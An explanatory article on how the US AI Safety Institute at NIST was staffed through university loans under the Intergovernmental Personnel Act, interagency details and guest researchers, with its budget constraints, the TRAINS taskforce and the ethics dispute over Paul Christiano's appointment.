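# How the US AI Safety Institute at NIST was staffed with temporary and borrowed personnel

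## What the AI Safety Institute was and why it needed staff quickly

The US AI Safety Institute (AISI) tested advanced artificial intelligence models and wrote guidance on their risks. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce, and had no power to regulate companies. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and changed its remit.

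AISI started with little money and with deadlines already running. Some of its staff were on loan from universities and other agencies, and others were new employees whom the government could still dismiss easily. These arrangements drew little public attention until early 2025, when a new administration set out to cut NIST's workforce.

### NIST and the executive order

Congress founded NIST in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards. Its laboratories keep the atomic clock behind official US time, calibrate instruments for industry and develop technical standards, including widely used cybersecurity guidance. *National Institute of Standards and Technology* (2023), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that NIST had about 3,400 employees and 3,800 "associates". The associates were guest researchers, contractors and others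 whom NIST did not employ. NIST therefore had long experience of working with outsiders before AISI existed.

It also had a record in AI. In January 2023 it published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI systems. When President Biden signed an order on AI on October 30, 2023 (President Trump revoked it in January 2025), much of the technical work went to NIST. The text, *Executive Order 14110* in the Federal Register (2023), gave the agency 270 days for its main tasks:

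- a companion to the Risk Management Framework for generative AI, and another to NIST's existing framework for secure software development;
- an initiative to create guidance and benchmarks for evaluating what AI systems can do, with a focus on harmful capabilities such as those in cybersecurity and biosecurity;
- guidelines for red-teaming, meaning structured attempts to find flaws in a system, together with work on test environments.

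The order also gave the Office of Management and Budget, part of the White House, 150 days to issue guidance on agencies' own use of AI. Once that guidance was issued, NIST had 90 days to produce tools to help agencies follow its rules on managing risk. NIST also had a year from the date of the order to write guidelines on differential privacy, a mathematical way to limit what published data reveal about individuals. The order provided no money, and its closing provisions made all of this "subject to the availability of appropriations."

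The number of requirements in the order depends on how they are counted. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives more than 100 for federal agencies, while Axios, in January 2024, cited a Stanford tracker that listed 150. Industry sources told Axios that NIST had the heaviest workload of any agency, at a time when it also faced a maintenance backlog of nearly $900 million.

The order gave the 270-day tasks to the Secretary of Commerce, acting through NIST's director, in a section that did not mention a new institute. According to NIST, the Vice President and Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute a few days later. It had no leaders for another three months, by which time 100 of the 270 days had passed. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* records that on February 7, 2024, Raimondo named Elizabeth Kelly as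 director and Elham Tabassi as chief technology officer. Kelly came from the White House National Economic Council, where she had helped shape the order. Tabassi was a senior NIST scientist who had led the work on the Risk Management Framework. VentureBeat noted that the appointments seemed to be the first major news of the institute since its founding, and that few details had emerged about how it would work or who would pay for it.

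Kelly described the plan in July 2024 in a conversation at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, published as *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The institute would test new models before their release, issue guidance for developers and do its own research. She called this an unusual mix for a government body and likened the job to building "a nimble startup" inside government. Testing a frontier model takes people who know how such models work, and most of them worked for AI companies or universities. Her head of safety, Paul Christiano, co-invented reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. She said the institute was also recruiting researchers from MIT and Stanford to work with NIST's existing scientists.

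NIST released the main documents on July 26, 2024, 270 days after the order. Kelly called the timeline "aggressive" and said that no part of the government had missed a deadline under the order. The documents show that NIST could meet a tight deadline, but they are little evidence of how much of the work newcomers did, because NIST's established AI staff had been working on the same subjects for years.

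### Little money, and late

For fiscal 2024, which ended that September, the institute had roughly $10 million. A bipartisan group of senators had requested that amount in January 2024. Senator Jeanne Shaheen, who chaired the subcommittee responsible for the Commerce Department's budget, told Axios that it was "a reasonable start." An executive of the industry group TechNet called it "inadequate." Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, described the institute to VentureBeat as an unfunded mandate and contrasted it with the UK's effort, which she said had $100 million.

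NIST, AISI's parent agency, was in no position to make up the difference. Its total funding fell from $1,627.3 million in fiscal 2023 to $1,460.0 million in fiscal 2024, according to its budget slides, and $10 million was about 0.7 percent of the 2024 total. Its director, Laurie Locascio, told a House committee in May 2024 that the cut had led the agency to freeze hiring, take fewer students and postdoctoral researchers, and scale back some programs (Taylor 2024, *NIST Director Testifies on Budget Challenges*). AISI was therefore trying to grow during a general hiring freeze. The committee's chairman, Frank Lucas, praised NIST's work on AI but worried that new duties would distract a small agency from its core programs.

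NIST did ask for permanent staff. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2025 Budget Submission to Congress* (2024), sent that March, sought an extra $47.7 million for AI, on top of a base of $35 million and 28 positions. The request covered both the institute and NIST's wider AI research, without dividing the money between them. NIST asked for 44 full-time, permanent positions. The request is sometimes summarized as 33 new posts because NIST counted the positions as 33 full-time equivalents, expecting a quarter of the staff time to go unfilled. The positions included 14 computer scientists, 12 IT specialists and 10 social scientists, with salaries of about $99,000 to $164,000. Pay and benefits came to only $5.7 million of the $47.7 million. More than half of the increase would have gone to grants and research contracts, so even the expanded program would have relied heavily on work done outside NIST.

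Fiscal 2025 began in October 2024, more than two months after the 270-day deadline, so none of the 44 positions could have helped to meet it. The increase was part of the $65 million that the Office of Management and Budget set out for AI at Commerce in the President's budget, which included money to establish the institute. Instead of passing a new budget along those lines, Congress extended the 2024 funding structure in March 2025 through that September, according to a letter by Public Knowledge (2025), an advocacy group, for a coalition that supports NIST funding. The account that would have paid for the new positions received $857.2 million for fiscal 2025, according to NIST, less than the $975.0 million requested.

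### An agency that struggled to recruit

Money had long been a problem for NIST's managers. GAO studied the agency's scientific workforce from October 2021 to February 2023 and published its report that February, eight months before the order. Its auditors held 26 interviews with officials, including two group sessions with hiring managers and personnel specialists. They also examined workforce data and NIST's own studies, and compared the agency's practice with ten recommended ways of managing staff. NIST fully followed two of the ten and partly followed seven. It did not have the remaining one, a strategic process for planning the workforce, through which managers would have learned of a shortage in a field such as AI.

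Pay was the most obvious obstacle to hiring. NIST sets salaries within broad bands, and 978 of its 2,278 scientific and technical employees had reached the top of theirs. Managers in the Information Technology Laboratory, which does most of NIST's AI work, told GAO that candidates could earn $25,000 a year more elsewhere. Managers in another laboratory said private companies could offer specialists in AI and machine learning three times what NIST paid. These figures are managers' estimates, but officials from all six laboratories made the same complaint.

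GAO also found that a traditional source of recruits was shrinking. Applications to NIST through a national postdoctoral program fell from 207 in fiscal 2015 to about 145 in fiscal 2021, even though the number of new US doctorates in science and engineering rose slightly. The decline probably mattered less for AI than for physics or chemistry, because former postdocs made up just 1.9 percent of new hires in the Information Technology Laboratory, compared with almost a quarter in two other NIST laboratories.

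NIST had some ways to speed up hiring and attract candidates. Direct-hire authority, which lets an agency appoint qualified candidates without the usual competitive ranking, covered its scientific and engineering jobs from the middle pay band upward. NIST used it for 49 percent of its hires in fiscal 2020 and 2021 and saved 19 days on average. It paid recruitment bonuses far less often, to 38 of 829 new hires over five years. NIST recorded the bonuses it paid but not the ones candidates turned down, so it could not tell whether bonuses worked. Some hiring managers also did not know which options they had. NIST had built a dashboard to track the use of incentives by March 2026, but GAO still listed all three of its recommendations as open that month.

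Hiring managers at NIST said that most candidates wanted permanent jobs, but that the budget limited how many it could offer. They also saw some value in fixed-term jobs, which let them bring in a skill for a limited time and judge a person before making a longer commitment. NIST was using temporary appointments to get around a shortage of permanent posts well before anyone proposed an AI safety institute.

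### The federal AI hiring drive

To ease such problems across the government, the order created an AI and Technology Talent Task Force to speed up and track hiring, and told agencies to use every suitable hiring authority. Fortune (2024) reported that by January 2024 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's central personnel agency, had approved direct hiring for AI roles. It had also approved temporary appointments outside the competitive civil service for people working on the order. The direct-hire approval probably helped NIST less than other agencies, since NIST already had its own direct-hire authority.

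Federal AI hiring rose steadily from a low base. The AI and Tech Talent Task Force's *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* counted more than 150 people hired into AI and AI-related roles by April 2024, with 94 more due by the summer. These hires were spread thinly. FEDmanager's *“Unprecedented” Interest in Federal AI Jobs* reported that over 15 agencies had hired at least one. A White House fact sheet cited by Government Executive (2024) put the total at more than 200 by July 26, and Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, gave the White House's October figure as 250. Agencies planned to hire over 500 more in fiscal 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Here’s how the government’s AI and tech hiring surge is going* (2024). These totals cover the whole government and do not show how many people went to AISI.

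Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, told Axios (2024) that the government had been "flooded with applications" from good candidates who knew they would earn less. GAO, however, reported that specialists were scarce and expensive. The accounts may differ partly because the White House was describing applicants for a wide range of AI-related work, while GAO's interviews concerned narrow scientific skills. The order may also have changed people's minds about public service. In either case, an agency under a hiring freeze could not create permanent posts for these applicants. Buchanan also said that agency staff were carrying out the order on top of their existing work.

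### Routes in, and routes out

NIST could bring people into the institute in several ways. An Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) assignment is a temporary loan of a person, usually from a university, a state or local government or an eligible nonprofit. A detail is a temporary assignment of a federal employee who keeps a permanent post in another office or agency. A guest researcher works at NIST under an agreement without becoming its employee. A term appointment is a federal job with a fixed end date, which at NIST can be up to six years away. A permanent appointment has no end date but begins with a probationary period, which can last three years for NIST's scientists and engineers.

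The institute's founding documents do not show how many people came by each route. The Commerce Department's announcement describes the careers of Kelly and Tabassi but not the terms of their appointments. The budget submission lists the positions NIST wanted and omits its existing staff. Without a complete staff list by type of appointment, researchers have to piece together the institute's make-up from individual cases.

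How long a person expects to stay is a separate question from how easily the agency can remove that person sooner, though the word "temporary" tends to blur the two. A computer scientist who took a permanent job at NIST in 2024 could expect a long career there but still have very little protection against dismissal in February 2025. A colleague in the fourth year of a six-year term appointment had a definite end date but could be harder to remove before then. A professor on loan also had an end date, and a university post to return to.

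NIST ordinarily lost many more employees to expired appointments than to dismissals. GAO found that from fiscal 2017 to 2021, 214 employees left because their appointments expired, about 26 percent of all departures, while 29 left through other kinds of termination.

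## Staff lent by universities and other agencies

In April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named five more leaders for AISI, which until then had announced only a director and a chief technology officer. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), dates the announcement to April 16. By then 169 of the executive order's 270 days had passed. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gave each person's new role and earlier career:

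- Paul Christiano, head of AI safety, would design and run tests of frontier models. He had founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.
- Adam Russell, chief vision officer, would shape the institute's strategy. He directed the AI division of the Information Sciences Institute (ISI) at the University of Southern California (USC).
- Mara Quintero Campbell, acting chief operating officer and chief of staff, would oversee operations. She came from the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department.
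- Rob Reich, senior advisor, would lead work with civil society groups. He was a professor of political science at Stanford.
- Mark Latonero, head of international engagement, would lead work with other countries. He had been deputy director of the National AI Initiative Office at the White House.

The department's announcement said that two of the five people it named still had ties to their home employers. Russell still directed his division at USC, and Reich would be on "public service leave" from Stanford. For the other three, it listed previous jobs, which do not show who employed them at AISI. Conrad Stosz, who was not in the announcement, arrived the same month on a temporary assignment from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB).

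### How an IPA assignment works

A new institute that borrowed professors was following a common federal practice. Congress passed the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970 mainly to help state and local governments, and at first federal experts went out to advise them. *Governing by Assignment* (Cui, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a Stanford Law School study, found that within about five years federal agencies had begun using the Act to fill gaps in their own staff instead. By 2022, people on IPA assignments filled nearly one in eight full-time equivalent posts at the National Science Foundation. Under President Biden, the head of the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division was also on an IPA assignment.

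The lender can be a state, local or tribal government, a college or university, a federally funded research center, or certain other nonprofits. *Temporary Assignments Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA)* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2006), which sets these rules, also requires the person to have worked for the lender in a career position for at least 90 days. *Intergovernment Personnel Act*, guidance from the Office of Personnel Management, excludes students who work as research or teaching assistants, so NIST could borrow a professor but not a doctoral student working as the professor's assistant.

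Companies cannot lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, noted in November 2025 that this excludes frontier AI developers, which employ many of the relevant experts. It also found that the IPA and other fast hiring routes routinely take three to six months, which is quick by federal standards but slow for an institute with 270-day deadlines.

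Before an assignment starts, the agency, the lender and the person sign a written agreement. The assignment can last up to two years, and the parties can extend it for up to two more. After four continuous years, the person must return to the home employer for at least 12 months before taking another assignment. Either organization can end the loan at any time. Under the regulation, the side that ends it early should give 30 days' notice and its reasons "where possible." The loan also ends automatically if the person's job with the home employer ends, so a federal agency could lose a team member because of layoffs at a university.

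An IPA assignment can take two legal forms, which differ in who employs and pays the person. Under the U.S. Code's *Government Organization and Employees*, the agency can appoint the person to a federal job for the length of the assignment. The appointee then draws a federal salary and counts as a federal employee for nearly all purposes, apart from retirement and insurance benefits. The agency can also treat the person as on detail. The home employer then remains the employer for most purposes and keeps paying the salary, and the agency makes up any difference if the federal rate for the work is higher. Such an "IPA detail" differs from a detail between federal agencies because the person has no federal post to go back to. The U.S. Code's *Assignments to and from States* extends these provisions, which refer to state and local employees, to people from universities and eligible nonprofits.

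On an IPA detail, the agency can reimburse the home employer for all, some or none of the person's salary and benefits. OPM advises that the organization that benefits more should pay the larger share, unless it cannot afford to. In the same guidance, OPM promotes the program to agencies by saying that loans "may be cost-neutral," but warns against using them to get around limits on staff numbers. NIST froze hiring because of a budget cut rather than a staff ceiling, but an agency that borrows people because it cannot afford to hire them comes close to what OPM discourages. When the home employer bears the full cost, the loan also raises objections about outside influence, even though federal conflict-of-interest laws cover borrowed staff.

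The agreement sets out who supervises the person, and in practice the agency directs the daily work. OPM lets a borrowed person lead a project, assign tasks and set deadlines, but not rate, discipline or reward federal employees. At AISI, someone with a regular federal job therefore had to formally manage staff, whatever titles the borrowed leaders held.

### The loans from USC and Stanford

Russell's appointment is the clearest case of an IPA assignment at AISI. According to his USC biography (ISI, *Adam Russell*), he served "on IPA to the Department of Commerce" to help set up the institute and was responsible for developing its strategic vision. Commerce released the strategic vision in May 2024, about a month after announcing his appointment. It outlined plans to test advanced models, develop guidelines on evaluation and risk reduction, and carry out and coordinate research, according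 to MeriTalk (2024), a news site that covers government technology.

Russell kept his university post while at AISI. NIST's *Adam Russell* (2024) described him in the present tense as director of the USC division, alongside his executive title at AISI. The University of Maryland had earlier lent him to help launch a federal health research agency, and he has since left AISI for a third IPA assignment, at the National Science Foundation. The biography does not give the dates of his time at AISI or the division of costs between USC and the government.

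Cui and colleagues distinguish among loans that fill ordinary staff posts, loans that supply leaders, and loans for a single project. Russell's loan resembled both of the last two, since he held an executive title but his best-known product was one document. A short loan suits that kind of work because the agency no longer needs the author once it can publish the result.

Reich (2025) described his loan in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, a talk at the research organization FAR.AI in March 2025. He said he worked full time at the institute from April 2024 until January 17, 2025, the Friday before President Trump's inauguration. He thought he was about the fifth person to join, and said the institute hired him on the same day as Christiano.

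Stanford had planned for a stay of about that length. Stanford Impact Labs' *Rob Reich and Gabriel Weintraub Take Leave from Stanford to Advise Governments* announced that Reich would spend nine months at AISI under Scholars in Service, a university program that helps faculty take leave to work in a host organization. The university also expected to benefit, because scholars would learn about policymakers' priorities and could use this in their research. The program made the leave possible "in part," according to Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* (2024). Reich said he was also using his sabbatical.

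Reich told the FAR.AI audience that one of his chief qualifications was that he "didn't cost the government anything." Congress had never authorized the institute, he explained, so the Commerce Department had to build the team with "couch change" left in its budget. By contrast, the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing and research, had created a sizable team in the same department. The institute had roughly $10 million for fiscal 2024, which is more than "couch change" suggests, but its staff was small. Reich remembered 20 to 25 people at a team retreat in the summer of 2024, some of whom had just arrived.

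Reich did not name the law under which Stanford lent him, but he described one that lets outside bodies, often universities or foundations, pay for people to become full-time government employees. That law is most likely the IPA. If so, he was almost certainly on a detail rather than an appointment, because an IPA appointee is entitled to a federal salary. Stanford would then have remained his legal employer for most purposes, although he thought of himself as a government employee and worked as one.

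He spent much of his time on the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which began in San Francisco in late November 2024 with ten government members. He left less than two months later. He said he had seriously considered staying, but he was due back at Stanford in September 2025 and wanted to use the rest of his sabbatical for other projects. He was also unsure what would happen to the institute under the new administration. How long a borrowed professor stays therefore depends on the academic calendar as well as on the agency's needs.

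NIST had few ways to keep him permanently. It could have asked Stanford to extend the loan within the IPA's limits, but OPM tells agencies not to offer permanent jobs to people on IPA assignments, because it does not want the program to become a route to a new career.

Neither university loan added much to the institute's capacity to test models. Russell trained as a social anthropologist, and Reich is a political philosopher who told his audience that he had no technical training. Christiano was responsible for testing, and his outside ties led to a separate dispute. Two cases are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but they are consistent with the IPA's rules, which let AISI borrow staff from universities but not from the companies where many people with direct experience of frontier models worked.

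### What a loan costs the agency

Suppose a university lends an agency a professor for nine months, and the professor's salary and benefits come to $250,000 a year. The agency and the university can divide the $187,500 total in any way they agree on.

| Agency's share | Agency pays | University pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $187,500 |
| Half | $93,750 | $93,750 |
| All | $187,500 | $0 |

Paying the whole amount for one person for part of a year would have taken about 1.9 percent of the institute's $10 million. At the same hypothetical rate, 25 full-time staff would cost $6.25 million a year, leaving $3.75 million for computing, travel, research contracts and everything else. A few staff lent for free could therefore make a noticeable difference to AISI, though they would have little effect on NIST's total budget.

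The loan may cost the university less than the table suggests. If the university would have paid the professor during a sabbatical anyway, the loan adds little to its spending, and the university gives up only the research the professor would have done in that time. This may be why a free loan is easier to arrange during a sabbatical. Such a loan is hard to extend because, once the sabbatical ends, the university has to find someone else to teach the professor's courses and has more reason to ask the agency for money.

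### Details from other federal agencies

A detail is simpler than an IPA assignment because the person works for the federal government throughout. The State Department's *Foreign Affairs Manual* (1996) specified that a detail involves no formal transfer and no change in employment or pay status. The home agency remains the employer and keeps paying the salary, though the host can agree to reimburse it. The host directs the daily work. The two agencies agree on the length, and either can end the detail, after which the employee returns to the home agency.

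Stosz's move to AISI probably began as a detail, the usual way for one federal agency to lend an official to another. He had joined OMB in July 2022 and became its director of AI in March 2023. There he helped shape the executive order and led work on the March 2024 guidance on federal agencies' own use of AI. The release of that guidance started a 90-day deadline for one of NIST's tasks under the order, so the institute was borrowing someone who had worked on its instructions. MeriTalk called the move in April a "temporary assignment" and did not use the word "detail."

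On August 15, 2024, Stosz announced that he had become AISI's head of policy and that the temporary assignment had "officially become a full-time gig." MeriTalk reported this as a permanent move, but a full-time federal job can still have a fixed end date, so the exact type of appointment remains uncertain. Either way, he had left his job at OMB, to which he would have returned after a detail.

His case shows an advantage of borrowing staff from inside the government. Four months on loan let the institute judge his work, and let him decide whether he liked the institute, before either made a longer commitment. NIST's hiring managers had told GAO that they valued fixed-term jobs for much the same reason. OPM's advice against permanent offers applies to people who come from outside the government under the IPA, so it did not apply to him.

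NIST had lent Latonero to the White House before he joined AISI, although Commerce's description of him as most recently a White House official suggests that the White House had lent him to AISI. MeriTalk's *OSTP Taps Mark Latonero for New Role at National AI Initiative Office* reported, about a week after NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, that he was joining the White House on detail from NIST. He had been NIST's senior policy advisor for AI and had worked on the framework. If the detail lasted until April 2024, it ran for more than a year, and he returned to his home agency when he moved to AISI.

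It is less clear whether his job at NIST was permanent or had an end date. When the agency first brought him in, FedScoop's *NIST adds senior policy advisor for artificial intelligence* noted that he was also a research professor at Georgetown University, but did not report the type of appointment. The evidence shows only that NIST was his home agency in early 2023, and none of these accounts describes him as on loan to AISI. He continued to contribute to NIST's international work, and NIST lists him as an author of both the July 2024 and April 2025 versions of its plan for global engagement on AI standards.

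Campbell's status is harder to establish. She had been deputy chief operating officer of the Economic Development Administration, where she managed internal operations for 300 staff. That agency and NIST both belong to the Commerce Department, so she could have moved by detail, by transfer or through a new appointment. Neither the department nor NIST's *Mara Quintero Campbell* (2024) stated which. The "acting" in her title means she held the role temporarily, but permanent federal employees often serve in acting roles.

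NIST's staff pages often label a person as a federal employee, an associate or a contractor, but the label is blank on Campbell's page, on Russell's and in NIST's *Robert Reich* (2024). NIST last updated all three pages in June 2025, five months after Reich had left, and may have removed the labels by then. Any count of borrowed staff at AISI should therefore list Campbell's status as unknown.

### Guest researchers

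GAO counted more associates than employees at NIST, but its count of associates includes more than guest researchers. The Commerce Department's description of non-employees who use NIST's facilities also covers contractors' staff, sole proprietors under contract and visiting users of particular facilities. The categories can also overlap, because NIST's instructions for registering guest researchers allow an organization with an IPA agreement to act as sponsor. Someone on an IPA assignment may therefore also appear in the records as an associate.

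Guest researchers work with NIST scientists on projects of mutual interest. According to NIST's *Guest Researchers* (2009), a US citizen proposes an idea to one of the laboratory divisions, which then seeks approval from the laboratory's director. Foreign researchers come through a separate program, and Boulder Reporting Lab (2026) reported that NIST was drafting new criteria for it in February 2026.

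NIST's *Domestic Associate Agreement* (2015), a standard form for US citizens, sets out the terms for guest researchers. It has spaces for a NIST host, a project plan, a schedule and start and end dates. Researchers must follow NIST's rules on safety, security and administration, but those with a home employer remain its employees. They give up all claims to government pay for the work unless they already work for the government or come under a federal grant, contract or similar agreement. Federal money can still support a guest researcher indirectly, for example through a grant to a university.

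The 2015 form sets no maximum length for an agreement, and NIST can extend one. An earlier version, NIST's *Domestic Guest Researcher Agreement* (2010), allowed NIST, the researcher or the researcher's employer to end the arrangement at any time. The 2015 form omits that sentence but adds no protection against early termination.

Guest researchers are a poor fit for AISI's central work. Unless NIST approves an exception, they cannot join projects that may involve another organization's trade secrets. They also cannot work on projects under a cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between a federal laboratory and an outside partner. AISI planned to test unreleased models under agreements with the companies that built them, and such a model is likely to contain some of its developer's most valuable secrets. The results of guest researchers' work are also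 available to the public, which is a further difficulty. They could more easily have helped with guidance or benchmarks that the institute meant to publish.

Neither the leadership announcement nor Reich's talk mentions a guest researcher at AISI. Associates did work on AI elsewhere in the agency, and a NIST staff list for one of its AI research divisions includes a large number of them, many from abroad, alongside federal employees and contractors. But they worked in NIST's established laboratories, so the list is not evidence that the new institute used associates. NIST also states that an associate "does not work exclusively on NIST mission-related activities," whereas the institute needed people who could focus fully on its deadlines.

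### What NIST keeps when a loan ends

Russell and Reich both left behind finished work that the institute could use without them. The strategic vision was public, and the international network had launched.

OPM allows an agency to give a person on an IPA detail ad hoc duties instead of an established federal position, so when the loan ends there may be no vacancy to advertise and no salary in the budget for a successor. In the invented example, an employee on the same pay would cost NIST $187,500 for the next nine months, to do work that it had been getting for nothing. Borrowing staff for free makes it easy to start a piece of work, but the people who set the budget may not see what that work would normally cost.

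People on loan also take the skills they gain back to their home institutions, as intended. OPM wants each agreement to explain how those skills will be used after the assignment. A federal employee sent out under the IPA must afterwards work for the government for as long as the assignment lasted, but a professor who comes in has no such obligation to the agency. Russell has taken his experience of setting up AISI to the National Science Foundation, his latest assignment, so the government still benefits from it, although NIST does not.

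Under the guest researcher agreement, NIST and the researcher's side share ownership of inventions they make together, and each owns what it invents alone. The government receives a permanent free license to use anything the researcher's side invents alone in the course of the work. Contacts and judgment are harder to cover in a contract. Reich's job was to bring civil society groups into the institute's work, and a successor would have had to rebuild many of those relationships.

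Cui and colleagues accept such drawbacks. They consider loans second best to fixing federal hiring, but far better than leaving the work undone. This reasoning fits AISI's position in the spring of 2024 fairly well. Hiring was frozen and no new permanent posts were possible before the July deadline, so the realistic alternative to borrowing a strategist or advisor was probably to give NIST's existing scientists more work.

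### The TRAINS Taskforce

AISI also used the knowledge of experts who never joined it. On November 20, 2024, it announced the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it would chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the initial members:

- the Department of Defense, including the National Security Agency and the department's AI office;
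- ten national laboratories and their parent, the Department of Energy;
- the Department of Homeland Security and its cybersecurity agency;
- the National Institutes of Health.

The members were to develop evaluation methods and benchmarks together and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises. The subjects included nuclear, chemical and biological security, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Each agency would contribute expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Because the members were organizations, a government scientist could take part without a detail or a new employer, salary or supervisor.

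For questions about nuclear or biological weapons, the taskforce was probably more useful than borrowing individual scientists. NIST could also have borrowed them, since most of the Energy Department's national laboratories are federally funded research centers, which can lend staff under the IPA. But a weapons scientist on loan to NIST would have left the laboratory's equipment and colleagues behind. The taskforce gave AISI access to the scientists, their colleagues and their equipment, in fields too broad for its 20 or 25 people to cover themselves.

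The drawback was that a scientist at a national laboratory still answered to the laboratory, whereas NIST could direct the daily work of Russell or Stosz. As chair, AISI could propose a joint test, but the other agencies had their own missions and decided how much staff time to give it.

The institute's consortium drew on outside expertise on a larger scale. It had more than 290 member organizations and a manager from NIST's permanent laboratories, according to NIST's *Kamie Roberts*. Companies could join, so AISI could use it to consult the AI developers that could not lend staff under the IPA. But consulting a company's engineers did not add them to AISI's team, and the institute still needed its own people to run the tests.

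The taskforce continued after AISI became CAISI in June 2025. By May 2026 it had participants from more than ten agencies.

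## Outside pay and conflicts of interest

Stanford lent Reich to AISI at no charge to the government. Christiano had run a team at OpenAI, one of the companies whose models the institute meant to test. In 2024 critics in Congress and the press objected to both kinds of tie, and to the influence of philanthropists who fear an AI catastrophe. Federal ethics law deals with each kind of tie differently, though the critics often treated all of these concerns as one problem.

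### Three kinds of tie

The main criminal conflict-of-interest law bars officials from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would directly and predictably affect their financial interests. GAO's *Personnel Mobility Program* (2022) explains that an outside employer's financial interests count as the official's own. AISI's critics worried more broadly that any outside tie might lead an official to favor someone other than the public.

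| Situation | Example at AISI | What the criminal law requires |
|---|---|---|
| An outside body pays the official during government service | Reich, on loan from Stanford | The official must stay out of matters that would affect the outside employer's finances |
| The official used to work for an AI company | Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | Nothing, unless a financial interest remains, such as shares |
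| The official shares a funder's outlook | Christiano, according to his critics | Nothing |

The law would have barred Reich from helping to decide on a NIST grant to Stanford, for example. His work, with civil society groups and on the international network, gave him few obvious chances to benefit the university. Even so, Reich called it "bizarre" that outside bodies could pay for federal staff. He had also sat on the board of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, when it created Open Philanthropy, a foundation that is a major funder of AI safety work. He knew many people in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into AI safety, but described his relationship with it as "love-hate."

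Christiano, by contrast, was a government employee. His NIST staff page, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, has the label that NIST gives to federal employees. The label does not show whether his appointment was permanent or had an end date. He could also have held an IPA appointment, since those appointees count as federal employees too, but the accounts of his hiring do not mention a loan. In any of these cases he would have drawn a federal salary, so the objection to outside pay does not apply to him.

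### Which ethics rules apply

People on an IPA detail stay on their home employer's payroll, but federal law treats them as employees of the host agency for most ethics purposes. They must follow the rule on financial conflicts of interest and may not accept outside pay for representing others before the government. The law also bars them from disclosing companies' trade secrets, which matters at an institute that tests unreleased models. After they leave, they may not lobby the government for someone else on a specific case in which they played a substantial part. Energy Department officials told GAO that this restriction had led some candidates to turn down IPA details.

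Financial disclosure requirements vary by position. A person on detail must file a public report if the government has designated the position for public filing and the person expects to serve more than 60 days in a year. Someone with ad hoc duties generally does not have to file publicly, though the agency may require a confidential report. An advisor on loan could therefore disclose a conflict to the agency's ethics lawyers but not to the public.

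GAO looked at how the Departments of Defense and Energy, the General Services Administration and NASA applied these rules. It did not examine the Commerce Department. Officials at all four agencies said they checked borrowed staff for financial conflicts in the same way as permanent employees. But in 2017 the National Science Foundation's inspector general found that the foundation needed better conflict-of-interest controls for people on loan. As early as 1989, GAO's summary *Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970* noted that agencies did not always make people on detail file financial disclosure reports.

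For someone who has left a company, the more relevant rule is a federal impartiality standard. An official should generally stay out of matters in which a former employer is a party for a year after leaving that employer, if a reasonable person would question the official's impartiality. The agency can make exceptions. Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so the year had ended well before he joined AISI. His tie to Anthropic, another leading AI developer, was more recent. He was a trustee of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, until April 2024, when he stepped down to take the government job. The standard may have limited his work on Anthropic's models in his first year.

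### The dispute over Christiano's appointment

In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment. It cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" but did not say whether they worked at NIST. According to the report, employees feared that his association with effective altruism would compromise the institute's objectivity. They were also concerned about longtermism, a related view that gives great weight to the long-term future. One source said that NIST had rushed him through the hiring process, and the choice reportedly came directly from Raimondo. VentureBeat described the post as non-political.

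The employees' reported concern was mainly about his outlook. SiliconANGLE (2024) later noted that some people had called him an "AI doomer" and that in a 2023 podcast he had spoken of a 50/50 chance of doom from AI. Someone with that view might focus too much on unlikely disasters and too little on present harms such as bias or fraud. But the executive order had already directed the government to evaluate dangerous capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, so it made sense for the head of testing to be interested in catastrophic risk.

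Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, made a similar point to VentureBeat. He called Christiano "extremely qualified" for the order's work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and wrote elsewhere that quick hiring deserved praise, given the order's deadlines. He also had some sympathy for the scientists because NIST, he said, was used to careful measurement and was now trying to evaluate "hypothetical risks" from general-purpose models. He hoped Raimondo would reconsider if leading scientists did quit.

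She went ahead with the appointment in April. Axios published endorsements from Susan Rice, a former national security advisor, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Rice said Christiano was the "caliber of expert" the institute needed, and Cuéllar saw the choice as a sign that Commerce would deal with AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way." Cuéllar became a trustee of Anthropic's trust in January 2026, well after his comment, and has since stepped down to join the company, according to Anthropic. His case is an example of how easily people in this small field move between public and private roles.

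No NIST scientist is publicly known to have resigned over the appointment. If the anonymous sources were right, the threats to resign are evidence of distrust inside the agency. But they came before Christiano had run any tests there, so they cannot be evidence that his views or his past at OpenAI changed the institute's work.

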